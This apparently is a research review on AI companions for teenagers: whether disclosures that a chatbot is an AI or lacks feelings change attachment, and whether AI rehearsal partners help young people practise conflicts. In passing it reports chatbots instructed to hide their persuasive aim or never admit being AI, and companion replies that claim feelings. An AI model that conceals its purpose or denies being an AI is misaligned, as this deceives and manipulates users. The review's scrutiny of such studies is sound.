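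A general forum for teenagers should be less skewed in either direction. In *AI Is Turning Too Human*, Zhu (2026) analysed 11,083 posts about AI from Reddit's main forum for teenagers, dated January 2023 to July 2026. The largest theme, at 37%, was everyday and social use, such as asking for advice or sharing something funny. One teenager followed a chatbot's suggestion on a date and then posted a warning to others. The odds that a post was mainly about companionship fell by about 13% a year, but posts about AI increased overall, so the number of teenagers with companions may not have fallen. Most of the teenagers' posts in the comparison with parents came from the same forum, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

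Some of these writers had doubts. One had felt praised and appreciated by ChatGPT and Gemini, then decided that it was like "talking to a mirror". Another asked why a robot understood them better than their friends and family did, but admitted confiding personal experiences to the AI that they kept from those people. That teenager still had friends but gave them little chance to understand.

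## Does it help to tell young users that the system is not a person?

Some of the teenagers who posted on Reddit felt guilty towards a chatbot they knew was software, and Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which people grew attached to systems they knew were artificial. They would have learned nothing new from a notice saying "this is an AI", though such notices are among the most common safeguards in proposed laws on AI companions. Teenagers may be less familiar with other facts about the system, and the evidence for disclosing some of these is more encouraging.

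### Four things a chatbot can disclose

A chatbot, or the app around it, can tell a user that the chatbot is an AI, that it has no feelings, what it can't do for her, and whose commercial interest it serves, and each disclosure corrects a different mistake.

| Disclosure | What a teenager might read | Mistake it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | "This character is an AI." | A person is typing these replies. |
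| It has no feelings | "It won't miss you when you log off." | It will be hurt if I go out with my friends. |
| What it can't do | "It hears only your side and can't come and find you if you're in trouble." | Someone who knows my situation is looking after me. |
| Whose interest it serves | "We make money when you keep subscribing." | It asks about my day purely for my sake. |

The clearest evidence that labelling a chatbot as AI and disclosing its instructions have different effects comes from research on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They randomly assigned people to see no disclosure, a prominent AI label, or the same label plus the chatbot's instructions. The instructions set out what the chatbot would argue for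 and how, and included an order to hide its aim.

People moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warm people found the chatbot. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, but at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those nobody had told.

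The effect won't necessarily be halved for young companion users, because the participants were adults in a single conversation and companions don't promote a policy. But the explanation, that people responded to information they didn't already have, might still apply. A girl who knows her companion is an AI may never have wondered why a company would want it to ask about her day. None of the experiments discussed here tested whether telling companion users about the company's interest makes them less attached.

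Companies would also have to disclose their purpose honestly. A company could write "We want you to feel less alone" without mentioning that it also wants to sell subscriptions. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

The plain AI label still has a use, because characters can contradict it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) examines whether language models admit to being AI when a user asks. It tested models under several conditions, including ordinary instructions, instructions to play "a female called Jane", and orders never to say they were AI. Getting models to disclose reliably across such settings remains technically difficult. A model that answers truthfully when asked could still role-play. A teenager writing a pirate story with it doesn't need repeated reminders that the captain is software, but she does need a true answer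 if she stops to ask.

### Being a machine and having no feelings

Children can accept that something is a machine and still believe it has a mind. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers introduced a robot as a machine or let children watch someone program it. Neither made much difference to how children saw the robot. Van Straten and colleagues suspected that children would respond instead to being told that the robot lacked human psychological capacities.

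One experiment tested this with 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9, who each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. It chatted, played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she explained what the robot lacked, such as emotions and self-awareness, or how it worked. After the story, for example, she said that someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand. The other children heard something unrelated, such as a remark about dragons and wizards in fairy tales.

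The children who heard about the robot's limits thought it less alive, less humanlike and less similar to themselves, and they trusted it less, but they felt just as close to it. In a later experiment from the same Amsterdam research school, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told children aged 8 to 10 that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Both trust and closeness fell. Closeness may have fallen because the children heard this from the robot, but the second experiment also had nearly twice as many children (276), so it could detect a smaller effect.

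The first experiment kept the robot's words identical in both groups and varied only the disclosure, so a change in the robot's manner can't explain the results. The experiments don't show what happens after months with a companion, and a robot that dances in the room is different from a character on a phone. Less trust would help a child who was about to take bad advice, but it could hurt one who had just worked up the nerve to ask about bullying.

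### What 284 pairs of parents and children chose

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports the closest experiment on adolescents. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 284 US parents, each with one child aged 11 to 15. Of the children, 94% had used an AI chatbot and 58% had used a companion app.

Parents and children separately read two conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. In both, the student is upset because classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and ends up thinking about raising it with the group the next day. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, wrote both conversations, which are 175 and 179 words long.

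One chatbot has what Kim and colleagues call a relational style. It is warm, speaks in the first person and promises continued support. A typical line is "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other has a transparent style. It states that it has no feelings and keeps to an informational tone. Its first reply includes "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting".

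The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 after reading its conversation.

| Children's average rating | Relational | Transparent | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

Of the adolescents, 66.8% said they would rather use the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one, and 19.4% found them equally good. Among parents choosing for their child, 53.4% preferred the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one. These percentages leave out the 31 adolescents who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. Among all participants, about 60% of adolescents and about half of parents chose the relational chatbot.

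The real difference between adolescents' and parents' preferences may be smaller than the measured one. The adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", while the parents' answer sheet also described one as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the other as the honest "helper" chatbot. The word "honest" may well have made parents reluctant to reject the helper chatbot.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. They also had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both styles equally, but not reliably poorer than those who preferred the transparent style. The study found no clear differences in depression, and the differences in feelings of isolation were too small to be conclusive.

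Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style can be especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. On the anxiety scale they used, the average for young people is 50 and a typical spread is 10 points. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 51.3, which is ordinary, while the roughly 35 who preferred the transparent one averaged 44.9. It would therefore be at least as accurate to say that the transparent style appealed to a small group of unusually calm teenagers. The family scores fit Kim and colleagues' conclusion somewhat better (46.6 against 51.9), but two-thirds of the adolescents preferred the relational style, so it didn't appeal mainly to troubled ones.

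### What the two transcripts can't settle

The children in this experiment judged replies to an imaginary student and didn't talk to a chatbot themselves. Their ratings of closeness are first impressions. A child who finds "I'm always here" touching when reading it once might find it hollow, or hard to resist, after hearing it many times. The ratings don't measure emotional dependence, and the study didn't follow the children to see whether they then turned to friends more or less.

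Kim and colleagues see the results as support for transparency, because the transparent chatbot seemed less human while remaining about as helpful. Their statistics don't establish that helpfulness stayed about the same. A non-significant result means the data didn't rule out a zero difference, which is much weaker than showing that the difference is small. To show that, researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then test whether they can exclude anything larger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for their AI label, but Kim and colleagues report no such test for helpfulness.

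The adolescents probably did find the relational chatbot more helpful. The helpfulness gap of 0.41 points is larger than the gap in trust, 0.31, which counted as significant. Judging from the spread of scores in the paper, the helpfulness gap is also more than four times its standard error, and about two is usually enough for significance. It was not significant in a model that adjusted for background characteristics, but it was in four of the seven alternative models in the supplement. Young people still rated the transparent chatbot as fairly helpful, at 3.88.

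The bigger problem is that the transcripts differ in much more than disclosure. Only one clause in the transparent conversation mentions that AI has no feelings. The chatbot in that conversation also never asks the student a question, refers to "many students" where the other chatbot talks about the student's own feelings, and ends with only mild praise, while the other calls the student "super brave". The student's opening lines differ too, with an awful day in one conversation and a day that "wasn't good" in the other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tone and relational cues are hard to separate.

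Separating them would take four versions of the conversation, and this experiment had two.

| | Warm and personal | Cool and informational |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't say that it has no feelings | The relational transcript | Missing |
| Says that it has no feelings | Missing | The transparent transcript |

Comparing the two warm versions would show what disclosure does when the tone stays the same. If adolescents liked both equally, a company could disclose that its chatbot is not a person without making it less appealing to them. If they liked the version with disclosure less, part of the appeal of companions would come from the impression that something cares. The experiment with the Nao robot suggests that disclosure has some effect of its own, but those children were younger and had a robot in front of them.

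### The argument that reminders could backfire

An app can tell users that the system is not a person once, at sign-up, or repeatedly. New York requires companion apps to remind users at least every three hours. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, criticised repeated reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They explained why in interviews and in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

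Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that users generally know a chatbot is not a person and become attached anyway, contrary to lawmakers' assumption that people become attached because they forget what it is. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius cites their own study of Replika users, who formed long friendships and romances with a product that its makers openly advertise as AI.

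They go further and argue that a reminder could *strengthen* attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, tease them or turn their classmates against them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener. Reminding a boy that no human is listening could therefore encourage him to reveal something he has told no one, and make him feel closer to the chatbot.

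The two researchers also worry that reminders could distress users. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which users can take comfort from a chatbot and also be sad that it is artificial. Someone who feels she has nobody else may feel lonelier when a notice reminds her that the chatbot is not a person. In the most extreme case, the researchers fear, a vulnerable user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. Laestadius adds that some Replika users described feeling suicidal when their companion behaved so strangely that it broke the illusion.

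Most of this is a reasonable case for caution, but none of the evidence comes from comparing users who received reminders with similar users who didn't. The young person's message shows that someone can have this wish, but it does not show that a reminder would provoke it. A companion that suddenly turns erratic is also a poor comparison for a calm notice from the app, because the user has lost the character she knew, and a line of text at the top of the screen needn't cause that loss.

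Their two main objections also partly conflict. If a reminder fails because users already know the system is not a person, it is hard to see how it could make them confide more. It might plausibly bring that fact to mind when someone absorbed in a conversation has stopped thinking about it, but a reminder that does this might also weaken the attachment. The theory does not establish which effect would be larger, and the answer could differ between a lonely 13-year-old and a 16-year-old who uses the app to write stories.

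### The case for reminding people anyway

In UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a researcher named Shen says that chatbots are so convincing that some users don't realise they aren't real. Shen's team thinks reminders inside the chat could help. Such users may be a small minority, but they would learn something from a plain AI label, and showing it to everyone else has little downside if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are wrong about the harm.

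Laestadius told Kokal that a person can know something isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. A statement that the chatbot has no feelings addresses that impression more directly than a notice that says only "AI", and this kind of disclosure changed how children saw the Nao robot. Knowing that the product was an AI didn't prevent attachment among the Replika users Laestadius studied, but a clear explanation of what it lacks might still have some effect.

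In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) starts from much the same facts as the two critics but makes a different recommendation. Oduro works at Data & Society, a research institute that spent over a year talking to chatbot users, therapists and developers. The users already knew they weren't talking to a person, so she doubts that telling them will do much. She would replace one-time notices with regular reminders of the system's limitations, its risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. A teenager who knows that a chatbot is software may still not realize that losing sleep over it is a warning sign.

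They also disagree about timing. Oduro wants these disclosures to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, to avoid interrupting others. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt in those conversations, and want researchers to find out when apps should pause the reminders.

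There are reasonable arguments both for and against reminding users during emotional conversations, because attachment grows in them but users are also least able to cope with a rebuff. What a reminder says probably matters more than whether one appears. "I am not human and cannot feel emotion" doesn't help a user who is talking about a grandmother's death. "Is there someone at home you could sit with tonight?" also makes clear that the chatbot can't be there in person, and it points the user to someone who might be. Until someone tests the alternatives, it seems safer to explain what the system is at the start and in calm moments, and to avoid fixed notices during a crisis.

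The critics don't object to honesty itself. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about whether it is a person, and that companies' marketing shouldn't blur the distinction. She also said that chatbot companies could settle the argument because they already hold records of real conversations, whereas researchers can't easily recreate an emotional crisis in a laboratory or get ethical approval to try. She wants the companies to share the data and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

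### What a 9-year-old and a 15-year-old may understand

Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of under-18s published between 2022 and 2025. The outcomes they identify include "dual consciousness" about chatbots, the same mixture of beliefs that van Straten and colleagues noticed with robots. They also report that children explain breakdowns in conversation in human terms, which designers of reminders need to allow for. If a character suddenly announces in a flat voice that it has no emotions, a child could think the character is in a bad mood.

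The review also found that fluent conversation is enough for children to treat a chatbot as human, even if it doesn't look human. Giving a companion the face of a cartoon fox therefore doesn't replace explaining what it is.

Jayathilake and Ma account for age differences by drawing on a framework that adapts Jean Piaget's stages of development to AI. At the earliest stage, which corresponds to ages 2 to 6 in Piaget's scheme, children treat the AI as a living companion. At the next stage, which corresponds to ages 6 to 12, they understand what the AI is for but not how it works. From about age 12, they can begin to reason about the computation behind its replies.

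According to this account, a 9-year-old needs something concrete, such as "It can't feel sad when you close the app." A 15-year-old can follow an explanation of how a program predicts words and how a company profits from her attention. But the stages describe how well a person understands AI, which age alone doesn't determine. A 14-year-old who has never thought about how a chatbot works may reason about it as a younger child would.

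Kim and colleagues' results also count against drawing a sharp line in the early teens. Among their 11- to 15-year-olds, age was not correlated with how human the chatbots seemed. Older adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly less, and they found the transparent one slightly less likeable and helpful. These correlations are weak (between −0.12 and −0.15), but they suggest that a 15-year-old won't necessarily respond better to a formal statement about AI and feelings just because she can understand it.

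### A reply that is both warm and accurate

Suppose the student from the experiment tells a real chatbot that the group ignored all their ideas and made them feel unimportant. A reply in the missing category, both warm and open about what it is, might read:

> It hurts to bring ideas to your own group and have nobody listen. I'm an AI, so I've never been in a group project, and I've only heard your side, so I can't tell whether they meant to shut you out or were just rushing. Is there one person in the group who usually hears you out? You could message them tonight and say, "I had an idea today that I don't think anyone caught. Can I show you?" I can help with the wording. If this keeps happening, you could tell a friend or an adult who knows you, because they can step in and I can't.

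The first sentence describes the student's hurt without claiming that the chatbot feels any. The relational chatbot in the experiment told the student "I hate that happened to you", which can't be true of a system with no feelings. A chatbot can be warm without saying anything false by paying attention to the details of what the student said.

The disclosure comes early, before the student has confided much more, so that it is less likely to feel like a rebuff. The system says once that it has never been in a group project and has heard only one side, because both facts limit how good its advice can be, and then moves on. A bare "I have no feelings" would be just as true but would sound like an answer to a question the student hadn't asked.

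By saying that it can't tell what the group intended, the chatbot avoids simply taking the student's side. The classmates may have been cruel, or they may have been rushing to finish a poster in the last ten minutes. A reply that assumed cruelty would feel supportive tonight but make tomorrow's conversation harder.

The question about one person in the group directs the student to someone they will see the next day, and approaching one person is less daunting than confronting everybody. The suggested message is short and contains no accusations. The student still has to decide whether to send it and deal with any reply, which a chatbot can't do for them.

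The reply speaks in the first person, which Kim and colleagues count as a feature of the relational style. Avoiding "I" wouldn't make it more honest. The transparent chatbot called itself "AI" and then said that "it knows" being ignored can be upsetting, which is also a claim about a mind. The reply does avoid saying "I'm always here", because the company could change the character or close the app, as users of Replika and Character.AI have found. A promise of permanent company would also be a poor response to someone who needs to sort things out with a group of classmates.

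The reply also leaves out who profits from the conversation. A hurt teenager shouldn't have to read about subscriptions in the middle of an answer about her classmates. That information belongs on the sign-up page and next to any payment button.

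## Can an AI help young people rehearse for human relationships?

A chatbot that suggests a message to send to a classmate could also play the classmate, so the student can try the message and see how it might go wrong. An AI used this way is a rehearsal partner, meaning that someone practises an interaction with it and then has that interaction with a person.

A rehearsal partner can run on the same language model as a companion, but it helps the user prepare for a particular situation, such as telling a friend that a joke has gone too far. The AI plays someone who doesn't give in at once, and the user gets comments on what they wrote. After the session ends, there is a real person to talk to. An ordinary chat with a companion can be about anything and can continue the next day. The character takes the user's side, and nobody comments on what the user writes.

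### Modelling, role-play and feedback

Therapists practised conversations with clients long before chatbots could. In social skills training, the therapist demonstrates a skill (modelling), the client tries it in a role-play, and the therapist comments on the attempt. Tang (2025), in *SocialWise*, calls this the gold standard for helping autistic people with everyday conversation. In a related method, a clinician and an autistic adult watched a recording of a conversation the adult had had the week before. If the other person had mentioned twisting an ankle and the adult had shown no sympathy, they discussed what the adult could have said.

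This takes a trained person's time, so few people get it. Earlier software was cheaper but followed a script. In the program FearNot!, children watched cartoon episodes of bullying and advised the victim as an "invisible friend". Reviewers of later voice programs for children named one common type "The Bulldozer" because it continued with its script whatever the child said.

A language model can respond to anything a child writes, which makes the practice more realistic but the software harder to control, so some researchers still prefer scripts. *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes robots for primary school pupils that follow a pre-planned script for the children's safety.

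### A quarrel over a birthday party

*Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for children aged 9 to 11 that combines a fixed situation with free conversation. The child joins a WhatsApp-style group chat in which a boy called Sagi has told his good friend Reut that she can't come to his birthday party because it's for boys only. AI plays both characters. Sagi is stubborn and writes short, slangy messages. Reut is hurt, and she presses the child for an opinion if the child stays neutral. A third AI character, a mentor called Lilo, coaches the child.

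Each time the child sends a message, the system goes through these steps:

1. An "orchestrator", a language model that the child never sees, reads the message and the recent conversation.
2. If the message is abusive, the software shows it to the child in red and withholds it from Sagi and Reut. It would withhold "You're so annoying, everyone thinks so" but let through "Not everyone needs to be invited to everything".
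3. The orchestrator chooses who replies and how difficult they are. Every session starts at the hardest of four levels. After two or three constructive messages in a row, the level drops and the characters become readier to compromise. Aggressive messages leave it where it is.
4. The orchestrator decides whether the mentor should step in, and with which colour of a traffic light. Red tells the child to stop and look at what they wrote, yellow to think about the other side, and green to go ahead.
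5. The chosen characters reply in turn. The models playing Sagi and Reut don't receive the mentor's messages, so they behave as if nobody were coaching the child.

A child who writes that not everyone needs an invitation might get a wounded reply from Reut and a question from the mentor about how that sounds to someone who has just been left out. If the child then proposes a separate outing with Reut, the mentor can give a green light, and a few more messages like that will soften Sagi. When the chat ends, another model writes feedback on the whole conversation.

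The design makes the rehearsal less realistic in two ways. Withholding abuse protects the child, but it also means the child doesn't see how a friend would react to it. Constructive messages also make Sagi easier to deal with, while a real boy may stay stubborn however well his friend argues.

Elbaum and colleagues tried Lilo with 28 children, each in a single session over Zoom. The children chatted for about 18 minutes and sent ten messages on average. Twenty-six of them completed surveys both before and after the session, rating themselves from 1 to 7. Their confidence that they could cope with unpleasant messages rose from 4.85 to 5.77 for messages aimed at them, and from 4.58 to 5.38 for messages aimed at another child. They didn't find unpleasant behaviour significantly easier to recognise, and the strategies they said they would use hardly changed.

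The study had no control group, so the rise in confidence could have come from spending an hour thinking about WhatsApp quarrels. The experimenters also read the confidence questions aloud, and a child might want to please the adult who has just shown them an app. Nobody checked how the children behaved in their class chats afterwards. Elbaum and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the study exploratory.

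The interviews are more useful, at least for designers. Children liked being able to make mistakes without consequences, and one pointed out that real classmates can hold a bad message against you a week later. Some found the characters Sagi and Reut convincing because they argued so much. But when a girl used the word "empathetic", neither character remarked on it, and she said real children would have told her it sounded grown-up. Another girl had failed to make peace between her friends that same day and now thought she had learned how, though only trying again with her friends could have shown whether she had.

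### What adults gained from arguing with software

Controlled studies of rehearsal have mostly recruited adults. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2024) is based on a theory that sorts what people say in a dispute into three main kinds: asking what each side needs (interests), appealing to rules or fairness (rights), and making threats (power), such as telling a roommate "I'm gonna kick you out."

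The researchers randomly divided 40 adults into two groups. Everyone watched a four-minute video on the theory and could read a summary. Half also practised on simulated quarrels and received feedback. Nobody trained for more than 25 minutes in total. Each participant then argued a new dispute by text with a researcher who didn't know which group they were in.

In ten turns, those who had practised appealed to interests 3.0 times on average, against 1.5 in the other group, and made 2.9 proposals, against 1.5. They used power 1.0 times, against 2.9. They did not do significantly better on a quiz about the theory, so practice mainly improved their ability to use it during an argument.

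This evidence is stronger than most because participants were tested against a human. However, that person was playing a part and gave way to participants who cooperated repeatedly, which is what the theory recommends. The test also came straight after the training, so it can't show whether the skill lasted.

*IMBUE* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) let people practise for conversations from their own lives. Each of 86 adults described two conversations they were dreading and practised the easier one with a chatbot that played the other person, such as their boss. The method came from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to describe the facts, say how they feel and ask for what they want while staying calm. Everyone had the therapy's standard worksheet, and a randomly chosen group also got a rating and suggestions on each message and could rewrite it.

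Skill scores rose by 17.6% among people who practised with feedback and by 0.1% among those who only practised. Both groups felt more confident about the conversation they had practised, by 43.6% with feedback and 16.9% without.

Lin and colleagues then tested everyone on the harder conversation, without feedback. People who had received feedback earlier kept their gain in skill, but their gain in confidence and reduction in fear were no longer statistically significant. Even the gain in skill is uncertain. The researchers hadn't tested anyone on the harder conversation beforehand, so they compared it with the first attempt at the easier one, and the difference only just reached significance. The scores came from the same model that gave the feedback, and the conversation was again with a chatbot. The result still raises doubts about Lilo, because Lilo's test measured confidence, and the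 gain in confidence didn't carry over here.

Later research explains why feedback matters so much. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novice counsellors practised with simulated patients, some with feedback and some without. Those without feedback became less empathetic, by about half a standard deviation, and ended well behind those who received it. The simulated patients were sceptical of suggestions, so the counsellors learned to make fewer. But the patients reacted much the same to kind and cold remarks, and the counsellors gradually stopped trying to be kind. A teenager who practises with a character that is delighted by everything could also learn that kindness makes no difference.

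In the largest trial, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 US adults each had three four-minute chats with AI characters who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. Of those who got feedback from an AI coach between chats, 22% showed an improvement too large to be measurement error, compared with 9% of those who watched two videos by a human coach and 3% of those who had no training. The videos lasted about a minute and a half in total but cut unwanted advice roughly as much as the AI coach did, so a short lesson could teach some of what teenagers might learn from an AI.

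Kumar and colleagues also found that people who described themselves as empathetic were no better than others at expressing empathy. That is a good argument for practice, since a boy can care deeply about a grieving friend and still reply "you just need to move on".

### Autistic users

The best evidence that includes adolescents comes from Noora, a chatbot for autistic people who want help responding to others' feelings. Noora opens with a remark such as "I'm feeling really tired lately". The user judges whether the remark is positive, neutral or negative, then types or speaks a reply, which Noora rates and, if needed, improves. Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025) explains that the researchers checked a pool of 330 opening remarks in advance, so the software never makes one up.

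In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people aged 11 to 35 to use the chatbot Noora or join a waiting list. Those using Noora were asked to answer ten remarks a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Everyone had an informal conversation with a human before and after this period. Dolan (2026) reports in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* that the Noora group's share of empathetic responses in these conversations rose from about 17% to 51%, while the waiting-list group's share hardly changed.

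That is an impressive gain in conversation with a person after so little practice. But the trial was small, and a malfunction forced the researchers to replace the first ten people in the Noora group with new recruits, which weakens the randomisation.

The human partner also had long experience of working with autistic people, which may have made practice easier than ordinary conversation. In a study of a different kind of training, the adult partner waited with an encouraging expression when an adolescent hesitated. *Supporting the Conversational Behavior of Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorders* warns that people at school may not do the same. Koegel's team has since tested Noora with three hospital interns aged 19 to 22. Job coaches mentioned mistakes or stress, unannounced, in conversations at work, and all three interns responded with empathy more often once they had begun practising.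 These conversations were closer to ordinary life than a scheduled video call, although they were with job coaches rather than classmates.

SocialWise covers a wider range of situations, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A user picks a scenario, such as ordering food or joining a group, or types in their own. They talk to an AI character and can press a button for feedback, which draws on a library of therapy documents and suggests other wording. Tang surveyed 34 autistic adults, who rated it 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, and all said they would recommend it. Half named less anxiety in real conversations as a benefit. Participants needed to have completed only one role-play, so some may have had little chance to find out whether it made them less anxious. There was no comparison group, and nobody observed their conversations.

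### Who was on the other side of the test

Transfer is the use of a practised skill later, with real people. These studies differ widely in how closely they tested it.

| Study | Who practised | Who they were tested with | Skill improved in that test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbaum and colleagues | 28 children aged 9 to 11 | Nobody; they rated their own confidence | Not measured |
| Tang | 34 autistic adults | Nobody; they gave their opinions | Not measured |
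| Kumar and colleagues | 968 adults | AI characters | Yes, with coaching |
| Louie and colleagues | 94 novice counsellors | Simulated patients | Partly, with feedback |
| Lin and colleagues | 86 adults | A chatbot, in a harder situation | Probably, with feedback |
| Shaikh and colleagues | 40 adults | A researcher playing a part | Yes |
| Koegel and colleagues | 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 | An experienced professional | Yes |

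None of the studies in the table had participants talk to a friend. A friend remembers last term's argument and may tell other people what you said. The person who has rehearsed also has something to lose, and may be unable to say in person what came easily on a screen. A convincing study would ask participants' friends some weeks later whether anything had changed, without telling them who had practised.

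### Do companions already do this?

Defenders of AI companions can point to Robb and Mann's 2025 survey, in which 39% of the teenagers who used companions said they had applied in real life social skills they had practised with one. The figure was 45% among girls and 34% among boys. Starting conversations was the most common skill (18%), followed by giving advice (14%) and expressing emotions (13%). Because not all the teenagers surveyed used companions, the 39% is about 28% of the full sample.

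The question is a poor test of whether skills practised with an AI companion carry over to real life. It asked teenagers which of several skills "you've practiced with AI companions" they had used in real life, and the main alternative was to say that they don't use companions for practice. 60% of users chose that alternative, and 99% either chose it or named a skill. Taken literally, this means that almost everyone who practised with a companion went on to use a skill in real life. More likely, the question gave teenagers no way to say that they had practised a skill and never used it, or had used it and found that it didn't help.

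Most teenagers start conversations and give advice whether or not they use companions. A girl who chats with a companion and later talks to a new classmate can truthfully report using social skills she practised with it, even if the companion made no difference. When the survey asked users for up to three reasons for using companions, only 7% chose practising social skills. Most of those who reported practising therefore probably did so while chatting for other reasons.

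Only 11% of users said they had applied practice in apologising or resolving conflicts, and ordinary companions are least suitable for this kind of practice. Shaikh and colleagues compared their full system with a plain version, in which they simply told GPT-4 to act out a quarrel. The plain version became agreeable too quickly and offered solutions even when the user had made no effort. Two of the researchers, who did not know which version had written each reply, rated the two about equally realistic in the first three messages but found the plain version far less realistic in the last three. So a teenager who tries out a brief argument may not notice that the companion gives in too easily.

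GPT-4 is an old model now, and designers can make software hold its position. One child complained that Lilo's characters, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were harder to win over than his real friends. A teenager can also ask a companion to play an angry friend who doesn't give in, but someone has to think of asking, and a companion's usual persona makes it more likely to give in. Companions may well help with an opening line, but there is little reason to expect them to provide much practice in disagreement if they behave as usual.

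### When practice becomes avoidance

Rehearsal lowers fear, which can help a teenager start a conversation but can also make the conversation easier to put off. In Lin and colleagues' trial, people who practised without feedback were 25% less afraid of the conversation but no better at it. The trial didn't track whether people later had the conversations they were dreading.

The opposite mistake is to use the software during a real conversation. Some of the children who tried Lilo wanted it on their own phones, to consult during real quarrels, and two wanted more concrete help, such as ready-made phrases to send. Elbaum and colleagues advise against combining rehearsal and live help in one system for children. In a real quarrel, a bad suggestion can do harm, and a child who relies on suggestions may not learn to manage without them. They cite research in which pupils who practised maths with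 an AI that gave finished solutions later scored lower than pupils who had never used one. An AI that gave only hints didn't have this effect.

Adults can help keep practice tied to real life. Elbaum and colleagues suggest using Lilo in classrooms. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, Koegel recommends having an expert in the room, and says her team isn't trying to make the AI "a friend or a companion". Another approach is to help children during real conflicts. *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* describes a small robot, controlled by a person, that interrupted pre-school children's arguments with a noise and then guided them towards a solution. The children were already arguing with each other, so they didn't have to transfer skills from rehearsal to real life.

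### Who may benefit most

Teenagers who have someone to talk to and want to do it, but lack the words or the nerve, are the most likely to gain. Participants in the Noora trial were similar. They had volunteered for help with a specific difficulty, and the researchers excluded anyone who already responded with empathy more than 60% of the time. Teenagers who are already good at comforting friends are therefore unlikely to triple their scores.

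Practice does less for people who don't want to settle a quarrel. One person in the *Rehearsal* study learned the methods but barely used them, explaining that the other person had been rude and didn't deserve to get their way.

Some people also fail to act for reasons that practising what to say doesn't address. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, watched 34 adults aged 18 to 34 use a simulated social media feed that contained cyberbullying. Some scrolled past it, and others mixed up the bully and the victim for up to half an hour. Practice began to help only once they were paying attention to the people involved and saw that a public comment could influence everyone else reading. Participants who reached that point found tactful words without instruction. A teenager who says nothing while a classmate is mocked in a group chat may likewise know what to say but not have noticed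 the mockery, or not think it is up to them to respond.

Rehearsal is a bad idea for a teenager who is being threatened or systematically bullied, because it implies that the right words would stop the abuse. Shaikh and colleagues warn that their method assumes both sides are acting in good faith, and that walking away may be better in a dangerous conflict.

### A practice session and the conversation after it

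Suppose Leo is 14 and his voice is breaking. His friend Adam has started calling him "Squeak" in front of everyone. Leo laughs along, but he hates it.

The app starts by asking Leo what he wants and when he will next be alone with Adam. Leo writes that he wants Adam to stop using the name and stay friends, and that they walk home together on Thursdays. If he had written that he was afraid of Adam, the app would have ended the practice and directed him to an adult. The app then asks what Adam has done, but not what he is like, because clinicians advised Lin and colleagues to keep people to the facts. It also tells Leo that it will be playing a part and can't predict what the real Adam will say.

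Leo opens with "You're always horrible to me." The character replies that it's only a joke and everybody calls him that. The feedback is that "always horrible" is easy to deny, and that Leo could mention one occasion and ask for one thing. Leo chooses his own words and tries "When you called me Squeak at lunch, I laughed, but I hated it. Can you stop?" The character objects that Leo never minded before. After a minute, Leo writes, "I did mind. I just didn't say."

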